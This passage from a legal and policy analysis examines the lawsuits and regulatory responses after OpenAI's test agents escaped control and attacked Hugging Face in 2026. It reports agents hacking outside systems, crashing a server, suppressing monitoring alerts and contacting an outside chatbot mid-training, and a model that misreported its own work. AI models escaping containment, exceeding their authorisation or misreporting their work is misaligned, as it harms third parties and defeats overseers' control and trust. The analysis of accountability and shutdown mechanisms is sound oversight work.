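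The Midas Project has a fair argument that something is missing from the published reports. Showing that OpenAI promised to publish a tier for every category is much harder, and the company's qualifications would probably protect it on that point. An investigator with access to OpenAI's files could at least find out whether the company assigned tiers without publishing them or never assigned them.

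### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

The July attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of its role only after Hugging Face reported the intrusion. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company as defendants. The caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. SB 53 is not mentioned in the caption, the complaint's introduction, or the press coverage. It could still play a part in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, which can include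 breaches of other statutes.

Bonta had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53 addresses catastrophes, and the state had already said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. The Unfair Competition Law has no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

The state's first claim is largely about deception. It alleges that OpenAI told the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, and that this was misleading because OpenAI broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes. To prove this, the state has to show what OpenAI told people and that the facts were different, but it doesn't have to establish how secure a test environment should be. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning did not run on the tests at issue. That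 acknowledgment would support the claim if the state proves that OpenAI promised constant oversight.

The nuisance claim would still require the court to judge OpenAI's effort. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the attack was foreseeable and that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A judge would have to weigh the risk against the cost of better precautions, much as under British safety law, but here the state has the burden of proof.

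The answer may depend on OpenAI's records, as it did on company records in the Delaware cases. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. The state could argue, without an alignment expert, that a careful company would have stopped for longer.

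### The incidents that OpenAI had not made public

According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly reported 27 such incidents when the state sued, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Not all of the 80 were successful attacks, and the count depends on what OpenAI treats as a loss of control. If the state's account is right, a legal demand produced information about dozens of incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily.

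The state says OpenAI still gave it too little. It alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to share information. A judge could resolve this part of the dispute by reading the subpoenas and the replies, without deciding any question about AI.

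One alleged incident bears on when the time limit in a shutdown duty should start. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened.

A ten-minute limit that ran from the order would not have covered this delay. A better clause would start the limit when the developer's monitoring raises a serious alarm, and require an automatic halt if nobody responds in time. Inspectors could test both with a staged alarm.

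### What the state could win

California wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted the 80 incidents as one violation each by both named defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is less than one maximum fine under SB 53. To match the $50 million gain in the earlier example, even with a certain penalty, the state would have to prove 10,000 violations by both defendants.

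A court could count misleading statements instead of escapes. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on a count of misleading communications under the Unfair Competition Law and a related false advertising law. The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI's assurances about testing were less directly part of a sales pitch.

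The orders the state is seeking could matter more. They would require OpenAI to change its practices, remove the alleged nuisance, return money it obtained unfairly and give up the related profits. The court would have to specify the changes in practice. An order merely to test models "safely" would be too vague to enforce, which is why a court vacated the Federal Trade Commission's order in *LabMD*. Compliance would be easy to check if the order required monitoring on every test and an automatic halt.

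OpenAI's main public response is that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press. The company also points to its technical reports, stronger safeguards and a new system for recognising when agents depart from instructions. Not For Private Gain acknowledges that models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. The complaint about unequal treatment has some political force but may not help much in court, because a court can find a whole industry careless, as one did in the tugboat case.

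Bonta also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, citing its report that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and its research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that they should publish less. SB 53 doesn't protect a developer that volunteers a failure it had no duty to report, so a legislature that wants more disclosure may have to add such protection.

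### Florida's request for outside approval

Other states were quicker than California to demand that OpenAI stop the tests that led to the hacking. State attorneys general (2026) wrote to the company on 4 August that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. A coalition of 15 states asked it to stop the tests "unless and until" it showed it could run them responsibly, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026). The request would have put the burden of proof on OpenAI, but a letter can't force a company to comply.

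Florida asked a judge to impose something similar. Its original lawsuit, filed on 1 June after prosecutors had reviewed a suspected gunman's ChatGPT conversations, had ten counts and sought up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). On 28 September, Attorney General James Uthmeier moved for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent outside safeguards and approval (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). The motion also concerns children's use of ChatGPT, their data and claims about the product's safety.

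Uthmeier based the motion largely on warnings by OpenAI's leaders. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes him arguing that this was a rare injunction that "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed". Chief executive Sam Altman had called for the industry to slow down and told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could keep control of them.

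The argument is clever but incomplete. Altman wanted governments to slow all developers together, and a company can consistently support such a rule while refusing to stop alone. The orders that WLRN lists also don't specify who would give approval or what tests a model would have to pass. If a safeguard has no valid test, an approver could only guess whether it works or refuse approval.

Florida's power over work done in California is doubtful too. The state law cited in the motion allows an injunction "effective throughout the state", according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*. A Florida judge might be able to restrict how OpenAI offers ChatGPT to Floridians, but would struggle to supervise a training run elsewhere. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge returned it to state court.

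### The European AI Office

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It is unclear how the Commission's AI Office has used this power so far. A lack of fines would be weak evidence that the office has done nothing, because it can request documents and hold talks with a provider before taking any formal step.

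The EU's AI Office is better placed than California to pursue the missing risk tiers. OpenAI's framework uses the same four risk categories as the Code of Practice, and companies that sign the Code's safety chapter send the office a report on each model. Outsiders don't see these reports in full, so the office may already know whether OpenAI assigned tiers. OpenAI also has to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks regardless of what its framework promises, so an official could argue that tiers for loss of control should no longer be exploratory.

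The attack itself would be harder for the office to pursue, because the main model involved was an internal one with reduced safeguards and the European rules mainly concern models on the EU market. But only one of the two models involved in the testing was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, so the office could still ask about the other.

### Broken pledges as deception

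Deception law might also apply to pledges that no AI statute covers, including the White House Accord. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices, even if no law required the statement. On this theory, a developer that announces it will "ensure" its models don't hack other systems, then doesn't seriously try, has deceived its customers.

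The theory fits unproven safeguards well, because the FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company settled for $193,000 and agreed to limits on its advertising. A developer that advertised a reliable off switch without testing it could face the same accusation.

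A pledge about the future is harder for the FTC to challenge. A developer that tries and fails to keep its promise may have made it honestly. The FTC would then have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise or had no reason to think it could, which again raises the question of how hard the company tried. The agency would also have to persuade a judge that ordinary customers care how a company contains its research models. And a company can protect itself by openly withdrawing a pledge before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

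The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It must first get an order against the company, which then faces penalties of more than $50,000 per violation only if it breaches that order. California and Florida are already pursuing versions of the theory under state law, which allows penalties for a first violation, so the first real test will probably come from one of those states.

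### What OpenAI did without an order

During the same months OpenAI slowed or stopped its own work several times.

| Date in 2026 | Pressure on OpenAI | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | The Midas Project's first SB 53 accusation | Denied a breach |
| 4 to 28 August | State attorneys general demand a halt to the tests | Slowed some training from 18 August; restarted its largest run on 28 August |
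| September | California investigates; the Midas Project makes new accusations; another agent escapes on 20 September | Paused its most capable models; resumed on 1 October |
| 28 September | Florida asks for outside approval of new models | Cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 16 November | California sues | Defended its record and offered to keep sharing information |

Florida's motion deserves little credit for either of OpenAI's September decisions. OpenAI had announced the pause three days before the motion, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on the day of the motion because of tests it had already run. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks. The model was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, according to a *Wall Street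 Journal* interview quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi).

Customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business. thezvi welcomed the decision and noted that GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so skipping a version hurt the company less than it would have when releases were further apart.

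The August slowdown came two weeks after the attorneys general wrote, which makes their influence more plausible. But OpenAI attributed it to the attack and to early signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Its Preparedness Framework had no ready safeguards for a model at that level, so the company had to devise them during the slowdown. It then restarted its largest training run on its own judgement.

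The law's influence is easier to see in OpenAI's documents. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements, and the framework includes a loss-of-control category that the company's voluntary policy lacks. The investigation also revealed that there were more than 80 incidents, if the complaint is accurate.

A third possible effect comes from the agreements under which California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in 2025. The agreements preserve a board committee's power to halt releases and require directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a trial that it had formally requested delays to models twice and met no resistance, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain. The attorneys general did not create this check, however, because OpenAI had already given the committee a power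 to delay releases in 2024. The campaign found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, has its own staff.

Anthropic also delayed training and releases this autumn, although it faced no comparable state lawsuit over its agents. This suggests that developers were acting on more than their own lawyers' advice, but Anthropic could see what was happening to OpenAI and had its own incidents to explain.

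OpenAI responded more strongly to a milder incident once the attack was public. In July, before the attack became public, it resumed its tests three days after agents had crashed an internal server. In September an agent got only as far as a public chatbot, but OpenAI kept its most capable models paused until 1 October. By then OpenAI knew how badly an escape could end, and it also faced state investigators who would ask about the next one. Because both of these changes happened over the same summer, the comparison can't show how much of the stronger response came from fear of another attack and how much from fear of the law.
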